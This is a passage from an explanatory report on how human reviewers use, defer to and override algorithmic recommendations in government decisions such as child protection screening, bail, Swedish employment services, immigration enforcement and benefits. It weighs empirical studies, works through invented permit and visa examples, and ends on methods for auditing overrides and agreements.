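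The second of these experiments also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It could make an agency's overall override rate misleading, because if permit reviewers question denials for one group of applicants but accept them for another, the average will hide the difference.

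The first two experiments used ordinary citizens. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants might also differ from citizens for other reasons, such as training, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

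Experts in a real institution can also resist a score's influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university, a setting outside government. Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for more than 70 percent of applicants. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

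This is good evidence that a displayed number does not always sway an expert. But the officers were reading essays and recommendation letters anyway, and the university used the score to help direct their attention. A permit reviewer who can accept a proposed answer with one click is more tempted to go along with it. Lee and colleagues also cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges used the scores less over time.

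### Workload

Even reviewers who aren't influenced by anchoring may lack the time to disagree. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, the permit agency needs about 3,330 hours to read all 10,000 files. If it pays for only 1,330, reviewers can read about 4,000 files, and the quickest way to handle the other 6,000 is to accept the recommendation. A hiring freeze that halved those hours would cut the disagreement rate from 5 to 2.5 percent.

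There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is in practice. The campaign group Privacy International, in *Automating the hostile environment*, argues that backlogs and demanding targets encourage British immigration officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. This is plausible, but the group gives no figures comparing busy and quiet offices.

Workload also affects which remedies are likely to work. Warning reviewers about automation bias does not give them the additional 2,000 hours they would need to read every file. If the agency cannot provide that time, it could at least record which files reviewers opened, so that accepting a recommendation without opening the file is not counted as a second opinion.

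### The effort of an override

An agency can also make disagreeing with a recommendation more work than agreeing with it. The Virginia pretrial officers whom Riley studied had to justify departures from the risk tool in writing, and a tool used in British immigration enforcement also makes disagreement more work.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends enforcement actions for officials to consider but does not decide applications. Privacy International obtained internal documents through freedom of information requests and found that officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

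In August 2025 the group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The complaint also covers a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for people in immigration cases said officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons.

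The Home Office had defended IPIC in an earlier dispute over a freedom of information request. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting, and that IPIC is not a trained model. It also said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in a separate casework system.

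These points answer only part of the criticism. The Home Office denied having targets for the share of recommendations that staff accept, but an official with a target for the number of cases to finish would still have a reason to choose the quicker answer. It also matters little that IPIC is not a trained model, because people can defer to fixed rules as easily as to learned ones. Having to enter an accepted action in another system does add some effort to accepting, and may give the official time to reconsider.

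The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool in that earlier case, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not whether officials scrutinised recommendations enough. After the 2025 complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims but reported no finding.

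Requiring reasons for a rejection can be useful. It leaves a record that can help the agency find faults in the tool, and it may deter reviewers from overturning a right answer on a hunch. Suppose the permit reviewers read every file but must write a page to justify each override, so they drop the objections they feel least sure about. They might then correct 450 of the model's errors and reverse only 50 right answers. The disagreement rate would be 5 percent, the same as when they left 60 percent of the files unread, but the agency would make 600 wrong decisions, compared with 860 in that case and 650 under blind review.

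That result depends on reviewers being least confident when they are wrong. If having to write a page mostly deters tired reviewers with good objections, the requirement will do harm. An agency could test this by comparing offices that require reasons for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation with offices that require them only for rejecting one.

A Polish system for classifying unemployed people had an even lower override rate. Job center staff entered people's answers to a set of questions, and an algorithm scored the answers and assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Staff accepted the profile in 99.4 percent of cases, overriding about one in 170. At the permit agency, that rate would mean reviewers were opening only about one file in 20.

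The Polish staff showed little enthusiasm for the tool. The Berlin research institute HIIG says the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centers considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent thought the system should change. These figures show that near-total acceptance can coexist with widespread dissatisfaction. They do not show how many of the accepted profiles were wrong, because a clerk could consider profiling pointless and still think a particular profile was correct.

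### Fear of blame

An official who overrides a model takes personal responsibility for the result. If a permit reviewer approves an application against the model's advice and the applicant later causes harm, the file will show that the reviewer ignored a warning. A reviewer who follows advice that turns out to be wrong can blame the model. Green cites research in which automation reduced people's sense of control and responsibility, which could make following the advice feel even safer.

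Direct evidence of this fear is hard to collect because few officials would write it in a file. Some comes from child protection in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly given some teams access to a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. In one discussion, the caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score".

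The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision after seeing a high score. Both times, the team had planned not to investigate but then acted. In one, a score of 16 led caseworkers to reconsider ambiguous evidence of physical abuse. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led them to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. The wider trial also provided suggestive evidence that access to scores made staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, possibly because they feared missing a child in danger.

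Fear of blame may push reviewers toward one answer. Child protection workers have reason to fear being blamed for a case they dismissed, and a benefits officer may have more to fear from approving a fraudulent claim than from refusing an honest one. Such an officer would accept the model's recommendations to deny claims more readily than its recommendations to approve them, even if both were equally accurate.

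### Scores that staff ignore or explain away

Apart from those two cases, the Colorado teams mostly stuck to their own decisions. The county had told them to discuss each report and reach an initial view before looking at the score, and then to take the score into account. This order gave them some of the protection of blind review and may be one reason the score had so little influence.

Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores and found middle scores unhelpful. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home, so a team could have agreed on what level of risk justified an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues found no such discussion in the transcripts.

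When the score matched their decision, caseworkers acknowledged the match and moved on to the next report. The researchers did not observe anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. When the score differed, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool, arguing that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about the current situation. One team decided not to investigate a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the county had already looked into the family's earlier problems.

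Some of these objections were sound. The tool used past records of child protection and public benefits, not the contents of the current report, so it could not account for a new injury that the caseworkers knew about. But the caseworkers also knew little about how the tool worked, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. They examined its weaknesses only when its score conflicted with their judgment, so a score could reassure a team that was wrong but would rarely lead it to correct its mistake.

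The researchers found no significant association between the scores and the final decisions (p = 0.72, which means that chance alone could easily produce the observed pattern). They took this as further evidence that the scores had not led teams to reconsider. The result also suggests that the tool and the caseworkers were judging different things, since two good assessments of the same risk should partly agree even if neither influences the other. The tool predicted removal from home over two years, while the caseworkers were deciding whether a particular report called for an investigation.

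These meetings took place in one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. But other frontline officials have described similar habits. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports interviews with public servants who use algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, the next most common response was to avoid it, and deference was rare. Interviews probably understate deference, though, because officials who have unknowingly anchored on a recommendation will remember the decision as their own.

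### Reasonable trust in a good model

Deference can also be a sensible choice. A reviewer who has checked hundreds of routine recommendations and found almost no mistakes has good reason to spend his time elsewhere.

Whether he is right to do so depends on how often the model errs and how often he does. The permit reviewers catch 80 percent of the model's errors when they read a file, but they also reverse 5 percent of its right answers. If e is the model's error rate, reading the files prevents more errors than it creates only when

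0.80e > 0.05(1 − e)

which means that e must be above about 5.9 percent. The permit model errs in 10 percent of cases, so reading helps. If engineers reduced its error rate to 2 percent, the same reviewers would correct 160 of its 200 errors and introduce 490 new ones. The agency would then do better if they accepted everything.

Even with the original model, an individual reviewer may not notice much benefit from reading the files. Blind review of all 10,000 files reduces wrong decisions from 1,000 to 650, or by about one for every 29 files. At 20 minutes a file, a reviewer works nearly 10 hours to prevent one mistake and may never be told which decision it was.

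A model's average error rate can also be a poor guide to its reliability in a particular case. A model that errs in 2 percent of all cases might err in 30 percent of those with foreign documents, and a reviewer who trusts it in every case will miss the ones where his review is most useful. To trust a model reasonably, reviewers need evidence of how it performs on the kind of case they are reviewing, which they seldom have.

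A low override rate may only measure how much an agency's staff already trust the model. An agency that cites the rate as evidence for the model can therefore be misled, even when that trust is well founded.

### Does human review make bad models acceptable?

Governments often justify a controversial tool by promising that a person will have the final say. Green argues that this promise can do harm. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. All 41 depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he concludes that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do so reliably.

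If he is right, promising human oversight gives an agency false confidence to adopt a tool it should have rejected or repaired. Oversight also lets the vendor and the agency blame any harm the tool causes on the frontline official who failed to stop it. In the permit example, managers might approve a model with a 10 percent error rate because they expect careful reviewers to reduce wrong decisions to 650. They would get 860 instead, and each of the 680 model errors that got through would be recorded under a reviewer's name.

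Green gives examples from criminal justice and child protection. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk assessments in sentencing as long as the judges kept discretion over how to use them. In Pennsylvania, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended its child welfare tool partly by pointing to workers' willingness to use their own discretion. In each case, people's ability to disagree with the tool helped to justify it, but that ability does not show that they disagree when they should.

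Some evidence also favors keeping reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, even if an override required a supervisor's approval. Lee and colleagues cite research on call screeners in Allegheny County which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent.

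Despite their deference, the reviewers in the permit example reduce the number of wrong decisions from the 1,000 the model would make alone to 860. But not every group of reviewers would help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why a tool is suitable, with evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before they use it. He does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms or banning governments from using them. The hotline findings are compatible with his requirements. They support keeping those particular screeners, but a permit agency would need evidence about its own reviewers, working with their actual caseload and software.

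## When reviewers override a model, are they usually right?

The natural way to check an override is to see what happens afterwards. Suppose a visa office wants visitors to leave on time. If an officer approves an application that the model recommended refusing, the office can later find out whether the visitor left on time. If an officer refuses an application that the model recommended approving, the applicant never travels, so the office can't find out whether she would have left on time. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, the office can check only its officers' lenient overrides against outcomes.

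Even overrides that favor the applicant are easy to misread. In an invented example, a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants because it predicts that about 40 percent of them will overstay. Officers refuse 800 and approve 200, of whom 20 overstay. An analyst who looks only at the approved applicants will find a 10 percent overstay rate and may conclude that the model overestimates the risk fourfold.

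But the officers may have chosen those 200 for good reasons, such as proof of a permanent job back home, or they may have chosen at random, and the office's records would be identical either way. If 360 of the 800 refused applicants would have overstayed, the overstay rate for the whole group is 38 percent. The model was then about right on average, and the officers were good at finding the exceptions. If the officers chose at random, only about 80 of the 800 would have overstayed. The model was then far too pessimistic, and the officers who followed it turned away about 720 people who would have gone home on time.

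The office also cannot rank its officers by the overstay rate among the people they approve. An officer who approves only the safest tenth of applicants will have a low overstay rate, even if most of the people he refuses would also have left on time.

### What lenient reviewers reveal

If an office assigns files at random, each officer gets a similar mix of applicants. Lenient officers then approve some applicants like those strict officers refuse, and the office can see what those people do. Few offices assign files by lottery, but a booking or queuing system can have much the same effect. Economists call this *as-if random* assignment.

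Suppose a more lenient group of officers receives another 1,000 files, drawn at random from those the model would refuse. They approve 600 applicants, and 150 of them overstay. If the true overstay rate among applicants the model would refuse were 10 percent, only about 100 of the 1,000 would overstay, so the first group of officers must have picked applicants who were safer than average.

The office still doesn't know what the 400 people refused by the lenient officers would have done. If none of them would have overstayed, the rate for the whole group is 15 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 55 percent. Statisticians call these limits *bounds*. Without random assignment, the lenient officers might have had easier files, so the office could rely only on the first group's results. The bounds would then run from 2 to 82 percent. If the office assumed that officers choose at least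 as well as chance, the refused applicants would be at least as risky as the approved ones. That would raise the lower bound to 10 percent but leave the upper one at 82.

With many reviewers, an analyst can estimate a single figure instead of a range. The next table covers all the invented office's applicants, not just those the model would refuse.

| Officers | Approved, per 1,000 applicants | Overstayed | Rate among those approved |
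|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 42 | 6% |
| Average | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Lenient | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| If officers approved everyone (estimate) | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The overstay rate rises by 2 points for every extra 100 approvals. The last row extends that trend to an officer who approves everyone, implying that 120 of every 1,000 applicants would overstay. The strict officers approved 42 of those 120, so their 300 refusals prevented 78 overstays and turned away 222 people who would have left on time.

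The analyst can also use the lenient officers' approvals to test the model. She starts with their 900 approved applicants, whose outcomes she knows, and removes the 200 with the highest risk scores. If 28 of the remaining 700 overstayed, their rate is 4 percent, compared with 6 percent among the 700 whom the strict officers approved. In that case, the model would have done better than the strict officers at choosing which extra people to refuse.

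These methods work only if applicants are assigned to officers almost at random and officers affect the outcome only through their decisions. If lenient officers also sent visitors a reminder before their visas expired, their low overstay rates would partly reflect the reminders. The last row of the table also depends on the line staying straight beyond the most lenient officer. If the riskiest 100 applicants were much riskier than the line implies, 12 percent would be too low.

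### Overriding a working model

Two of the strongest tests of overrides come from bail and employment services, not from decisions to approve or deny benefits. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Detained defendants have no chance to commit misconduct, so the researchers had the same problem of missing outcomes as the visa office. They compared misconduct rates across judges who released different shares of defendants, then extrapolated the trend to estimate the rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for the group of defendants the algorithm would release at each possible cutoff score, which let them estimate the results of following the algorithm strictly. Comparing judges with these estimates produced the earlier finding that only about one in ten improved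 on the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applied the method to the Swedish Public Employment Service. An algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search for a job independently and that others join a program, such as coaching or training. A caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the decision. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the assignment is close to random. The data covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, who overrode the algorithm in 13.5 percent of cases on average.

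Rambjer first looked at the people caseworkers left to look for work on their own. A caseworker who is good at predicting who needs help will leave the most employable people to themselves, so a high share of that group should find work. The share who did was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

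The algorithm was not especially good. According to the employment service, it classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The service had also weakened it by varying the cutoff with the length of unemployment. Fewer than 5 percent of caseworkers outperformed the algorithm's original ranking.

Still, predicting who will find work without help was only part of the caseworkers' job. The service aims both to help the people at greatest risk of unemployment and to raise employment overall, and these aims can conflict. A person with very poor prospects may gain little from a course that would greatly help someone with middling prospects. A caseworker might therefore override the algorithm to give a program place to someone who would benefit more from it.

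If the overrides had achieved this, total employment should have risen. Rambjer compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often overrode the algorithm with those whose caseworkers rarely did. Going from no overrides to the average rate reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, or roughly one fewer person in full-time work for every ten overrides. Total earnings were about 3 percent lower. The estimated effect on employment within 12 months was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the data covered that full period for fewer than half of the jobseekers.

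Timing may partly explain the six-month result. People on a course have less time to look for work, and caseworkers sent more people to programs than the algorithm would have. Rambjer attributes most of the fall to which people the caseworkers chose rather than how many, but some programs may take more than a year to benefit participants.

The paper's measure of overrides is another weakness. The service's data had no single record of the final decision, so Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the jobseeker started a program within three months. If a caseworker agreed that someone needed intensive support but the course never began, the case could count as an override.

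### Spotting a faulty score

Reviewers look better when the model malfunctions. The best evidence comes from child protection rather than benefits. Staff at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports using a tool that scores each one from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. For more than a year after the tool's launch in August 2016, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of those records, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

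Staff relied on more than the displayed score. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. They were much less consistent at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only at the top of the scale.

The tool also flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used regression analysis and found a slight automation bias where an override required a supervisor's approval, though staff corrected the tool appropriately in most cases.

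These comparisons mostly treat the recalculated score as the right answer. They show that staff could often tell when the tool had processed the records incorrectly, but not that staff could improve on a correctly calculated score. One other measure, whether a social worker opens a case for the family after an investigation, does not depend on the score. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. This suggests that staff had found families who needed help, but the measure has its own selective labels, because social workers made this decision only for reports that staff chose to investigate.

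The hotline staff had two advantages that other reviewers may lack. They heard the allegation itself and could look up the original records, so they could see a family's history even when the tool's data wrongly showed a zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether staff who start after the launch, and never learn to screen calls without a score, would do as well.

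### Decisions with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial that compared decisions made with and without access to a model's advice. It took place in an American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care. They did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

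The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records rather than relying on later decisions by the same agency. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, since a child can go to hospital whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about the same share of reports as before, but those investigations covered more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

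From the teams' discussion notes, Grimon and Mills infer that the score drew attention to information the algorithm lacked, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The teams did not get this result by following the score, since investigations of children with high scores did not increase. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including some in which the teams had said they were unsure.

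The trial shows that access to the score helped, but it did not randomly assign any families to a decision by the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of such a policy, and whether requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring report would have helped. They concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. That conclusion relies more on modeling than the finding that hospital admissions fell.

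A score can also have a small effect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score made teams less likely to pursue low-risk reports but no more likely to pursue high-risk ones, and that the effect faded over time.

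This evidence is much weaker than the trial. The paper describes a plan to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool's launch, but later reports that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams pursued 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. This gap is in the opposite direction to the reported effect, so the two sets of meetings may have differed in other ways. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she has a stake in how such scores are judged.

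Neither study shows whether a particular override was right. A team that reads a low score and investigates anyway has overridden it, but the score may have prompted the question that led to the investigation. Counting that case as a failure of the tool, or as a success of human judgment over it, would ignore the score's possible role in the decision to investigate.

### Overrides and group disparities

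Even if overrides do little for accuracy overall, they can change whom a system burdens. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the Allegheny hotline's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. In reports where staff had discretion, that policy would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Under the staff's decisions, the rates were 62 and 53 percent, so the gap narrowed from 20 points to 9, as mentioned earlier.

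Nearly all of the change came from investigating fewer Black children. Compared with the imaginary policy, staff investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children, counting a child once for each report. A cutoff of 15 produced one of the largest gaps, but staff narrowed the gap at every cutoff the researchers tried.

Before the tool's launch, staff working without a score had investigated 52.5 percent of Black children and 41.2 percent of white children, a gap of 11.3 points. The tool and the staff together produced a gap only slightly smaller, so the overrides should not be credited with removing a disparity that the tool had brought to the hotline. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* likewise found that the launch had no significant effect on disparities, and that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them much larger.

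A narrower gap between groups also does not show that individual decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that different rates could be justified if children in one group faced greater danger. They found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained to predict better than staff did. But their interviews suggested that staff had a different aim and weighed the whole situation, allowing for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

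Swedish caseworkers also narrowed one gap, but they opened another and made some people less likely to find work. The algorithm recommended programs for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed this to 15.3 and 12.7 percent, mainly by adding people born in Sweden. Overrides reduced employment within six months among people born in Sweden and had no clear effect on immigrants. Caseworkers also opened a gap in men's favor. The algorithm recommended programs for 9.7 percent of women and 8.4 percent of men, but caseworkers assigned them to 12.3 percent of women and 14.3 percent of men.

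Discretion can widen racial gaps too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after the introduction of a risk tool. The gap grew partly because judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. An agency that looked for bias only within each office could miss the second cause, because the statewide gap could grow even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

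### Why the results differ

The share of overrides that are right depends partly on how often the model is wrong. When the permit reviewers read every file, 64 percent of their overrides are right if the model errs in 10 percent of cases, but only 25 percent are right if it errs in 2 percent. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but with the better model they have far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct answers that they might wrongly override.

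This explains some of the contrast between Allegheny County and the studies of bail and Swedish employment. The glitch let researchers single out cases in which the tool had failed, where an override had a good chance of improving the decision. The other two studies covered every override of a tool that was working as designed. The Allegheny staff might have looked less impressive if researchers had studied all their overrides of a working tool.

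Private information also matters, and Sweden offers unusual evidence of this because caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, a form of coaching. For people whom caseworkers left to search alone instead, the table below compares the share who found full-time work within six months with the 55.6 percent that Rambjer would expect if caseworkers had chosen people at random.

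| Caseworker's reason for the override | Jobseekers | Difference from random choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Likely to find work without help | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already receiving help from a job transition organization | 295 | −16.5 |
| Ineligible because of a seat on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the program | 195 | −32.0 |

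The caseworkers did best when they knew something the algorithm didn't, for example that the person was about to start a job. They also did fairly well when they predicted that someone would find work, so poor forecasting is unlikely to explain all of their weak results. This second comparison is rough because people recommended for coaching had already been out of work for at least six months and may have had different prospects from the average jobseeker.

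Overrides made for the other three reasons look terrible when judged by employment, but the caseworkers were not forecasting employment. When a jobseeker refused a program, the caseworker could respect the refusal or insist and risk a penalty to the jobseeker's unemployment benefit. Someone who values the jobseeker's wishes might call the override right even if the jobseeker was still out of work six months later. Across all the rejected coaching and other program recommendations, the employment rate was almost the same as for random choice. That average combines well-informed overrides with others that had nothing to do with predicting employment, so an analyst who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the caseworkers had no skill.

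Some reviewers are better than others, though it may be hard to tell which ones. The Swedish caseworkers who did better than the algorithm had about the same pay and experience as the rest, but they overrode it less often. An agency that gave wider discretion only to its senior staff might therefore gain nothing.

The direction of the override matters too. Swedish caseworkers overrode 54 percent of recommendations for a program but only 9 percent of recommendations to search alone. Rambjer's separate estimates of the effect of each kind were too imprecise to show which did more harm. The Allegheny staff found it easier to spot scores that were too low than scores that were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also describes a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with clerical mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient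 toward violent offenders, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. If benefits officers leaned the same way, they would correct wrongful denials more often than wrongful approvals, and their overrides could be mostly right in one direction and mostly wrong in the other.

Finally, the choice of outcome can determine the result. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. But an investigation can lead to removal, and children who are not investigated are more likely to be reported again. When the tool and the staff disagreed, the researchers could see only what followed the staff's decision, and had to use it to judge the tool as well. They warn that this may distort their estimate of the tool's accuracy. A visa office would have a similar problem if it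 judged its model by whether refused applicants applied again, since only refused applicants have a reason to.

### Benefits and visas

None of these studies directly tests overrides of decisions about legal entitlement. This matters for the 448 Swedish overrides based on company board seats, which were worse than random choice when judged by employment. If the eligibility rules exclude people who sit on a company's board, a caseworker who withholds the program for that reason has applied the rules correctly, and all 448 overrides may have been right in that sense.

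Most benefit decisions also have to be judged against the rules, because they depend on the applicant's circumstances when she applies, not on what happens to her later. The evidence that judges and caseworkers often predict worse than an algorithm therefore gives an agency little reason to distrust a reviewer who checks payslips against an income limit. He may still add up the payslips wrongly or misunderstand the rule, so the agency cannot assume he is right.

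An accurate prediction may not be a lawful ground for a decision. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a policy based on their tool's score would have predicted children's removal from home better than the staff's decisions did. But the tool does not use the current allegation, while state law requires staff to decide whether the child named in it faces an imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. Haim and Vaithianathan accept that the score alone gives the agency no legal criterion to act on. Similarly, a benefits model could accurately predict which applicants would later drop their claims, but that prediction would be irrelevant to whether they qualified.

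The Allegheny glitch, in which a database query returned zero for a family's past contact with the authorities, is the closest match to a common problem in benefits, where an online form records only one month of income. In both cases the model uses wrong or incomplete data, and a reviewer can correct the error by checking the original records. The hotline findings give some reason to expect benefits officers to catch such errors, provided they can see those records, rather than only the model's summary of the file, and have time to read them.

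Visa decisions can involve both checking facts and making predictions. The glitch study is the better guide when an officer checks whether a passport is genuine or an applicant has enough money. If the rules also require the officer to predict whether a visitor will leave on time, the poor record of most bail judges against an algorithm becomes more relevant, because they were making predictions too. But visa officers may know different things from judges, and the visa model may be worse than the bail algorithm. The bail results are therefore a reason to test visa officers' predictions, but they don't show how accurate those predictions are.

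Grimon and Mills's findings apply better to inspections than to decisions about who qualifies for benefits. The teams they studied could investigate only a limited share of reports, so choosing one family usually meant passing over another. A score that helped them choose could therefore prevent harm without more investigations. A benefits agency faces a similar choice when it decides which claims to check for fraud. But when it decides who qualifies, it can approve one applicant without refusing another, and it cannot justify a wrongful denial by pointing to someone who needed the money more.

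Overrides are easier to check in entitlement decisions in one respect, because the facts at issue don't depend on what the agency decides. If an agency refuses a benefit applicant and is willing to pay for the work, it can usually find out from her payslips and tax records whether she earned less than $1,500 a month. By contrast, no investigation can reveal whether a refused visitor would have left on time, because she never made the trip.

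## How can an agency audit overrides and agreements?

An audit that samples only the cases where a model and a reviewer disagreed misses any errors in the cases where they agreed. Suppose the agency in the benefit example picks 200 of its 800 disagreements at random and has experienced officials investigate them. They find that the model was wrong in 120 and the reviewer in 80. At that rate, the model was wrong in about 480 of the 800 disagreements. Its error rate across all 10,000 applications would be 4.8 percent only if it was right in all 9,200 cases where the reviewer agreed with it.

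Medical statisticians call this problem *partial verification*. Researchers establish whether the disease is present in only some patients, and the result of the test they are studying determines which ones. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it. A study based on the biopsies alone will overstate how well the test detects cancer, because few of the men whose cancer it missed will have had a biopsy.

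Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognized verification bias in 26 percent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Begg and Greenes also devised a correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes. It uses the share of verified patients who have the condition to estimate how many unverified patients have it. A benefits agency can do the same with agreements, but only if it has checked some of them, because otherwise it has no rate to apply to the rest.

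### Drawing the sample

The agency therefore needs a random sample of agreements as well as one of disagreements. A single random sample of 600 applications would also work, but it would include only about 48 disagreements. With separate samples, the auditors can check 200 disagreements and 400 agreements, as long as they later weight the results by each group's share of all applications.

Two large American programs sample approvals and denials separately in much the same way, though they check officials' decisions rather than a model's recommendations. For disability benefits, the Social Security Administration (SSA) reviews about 70 approvals and 70 denials from each state every quarter, then weights the results to reflect the state's whole workload. In the SSA's example, the accuracy rate is 94.2 percent, plus or minus 3.19 percentage points.

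Every week, states sample denied unemployment insurance claims from three separate lists, according to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B*. The lists cover monetary denials, such as those for insufficient past earnings; separation denials, which concern how the worker left the job; and denials for all other reasons. States also sample paid claims. The program is currently authorized through August 2028, according to the department's *Training and Employment Notice 10-25*.

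The sample of denials covers errors that the better-known figures on improper payments leave out. The Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* defines the improper payment rate as overpayments plus underpayments. An agency that checked only payments would overlook a worker who was wrongly denied all benefits.

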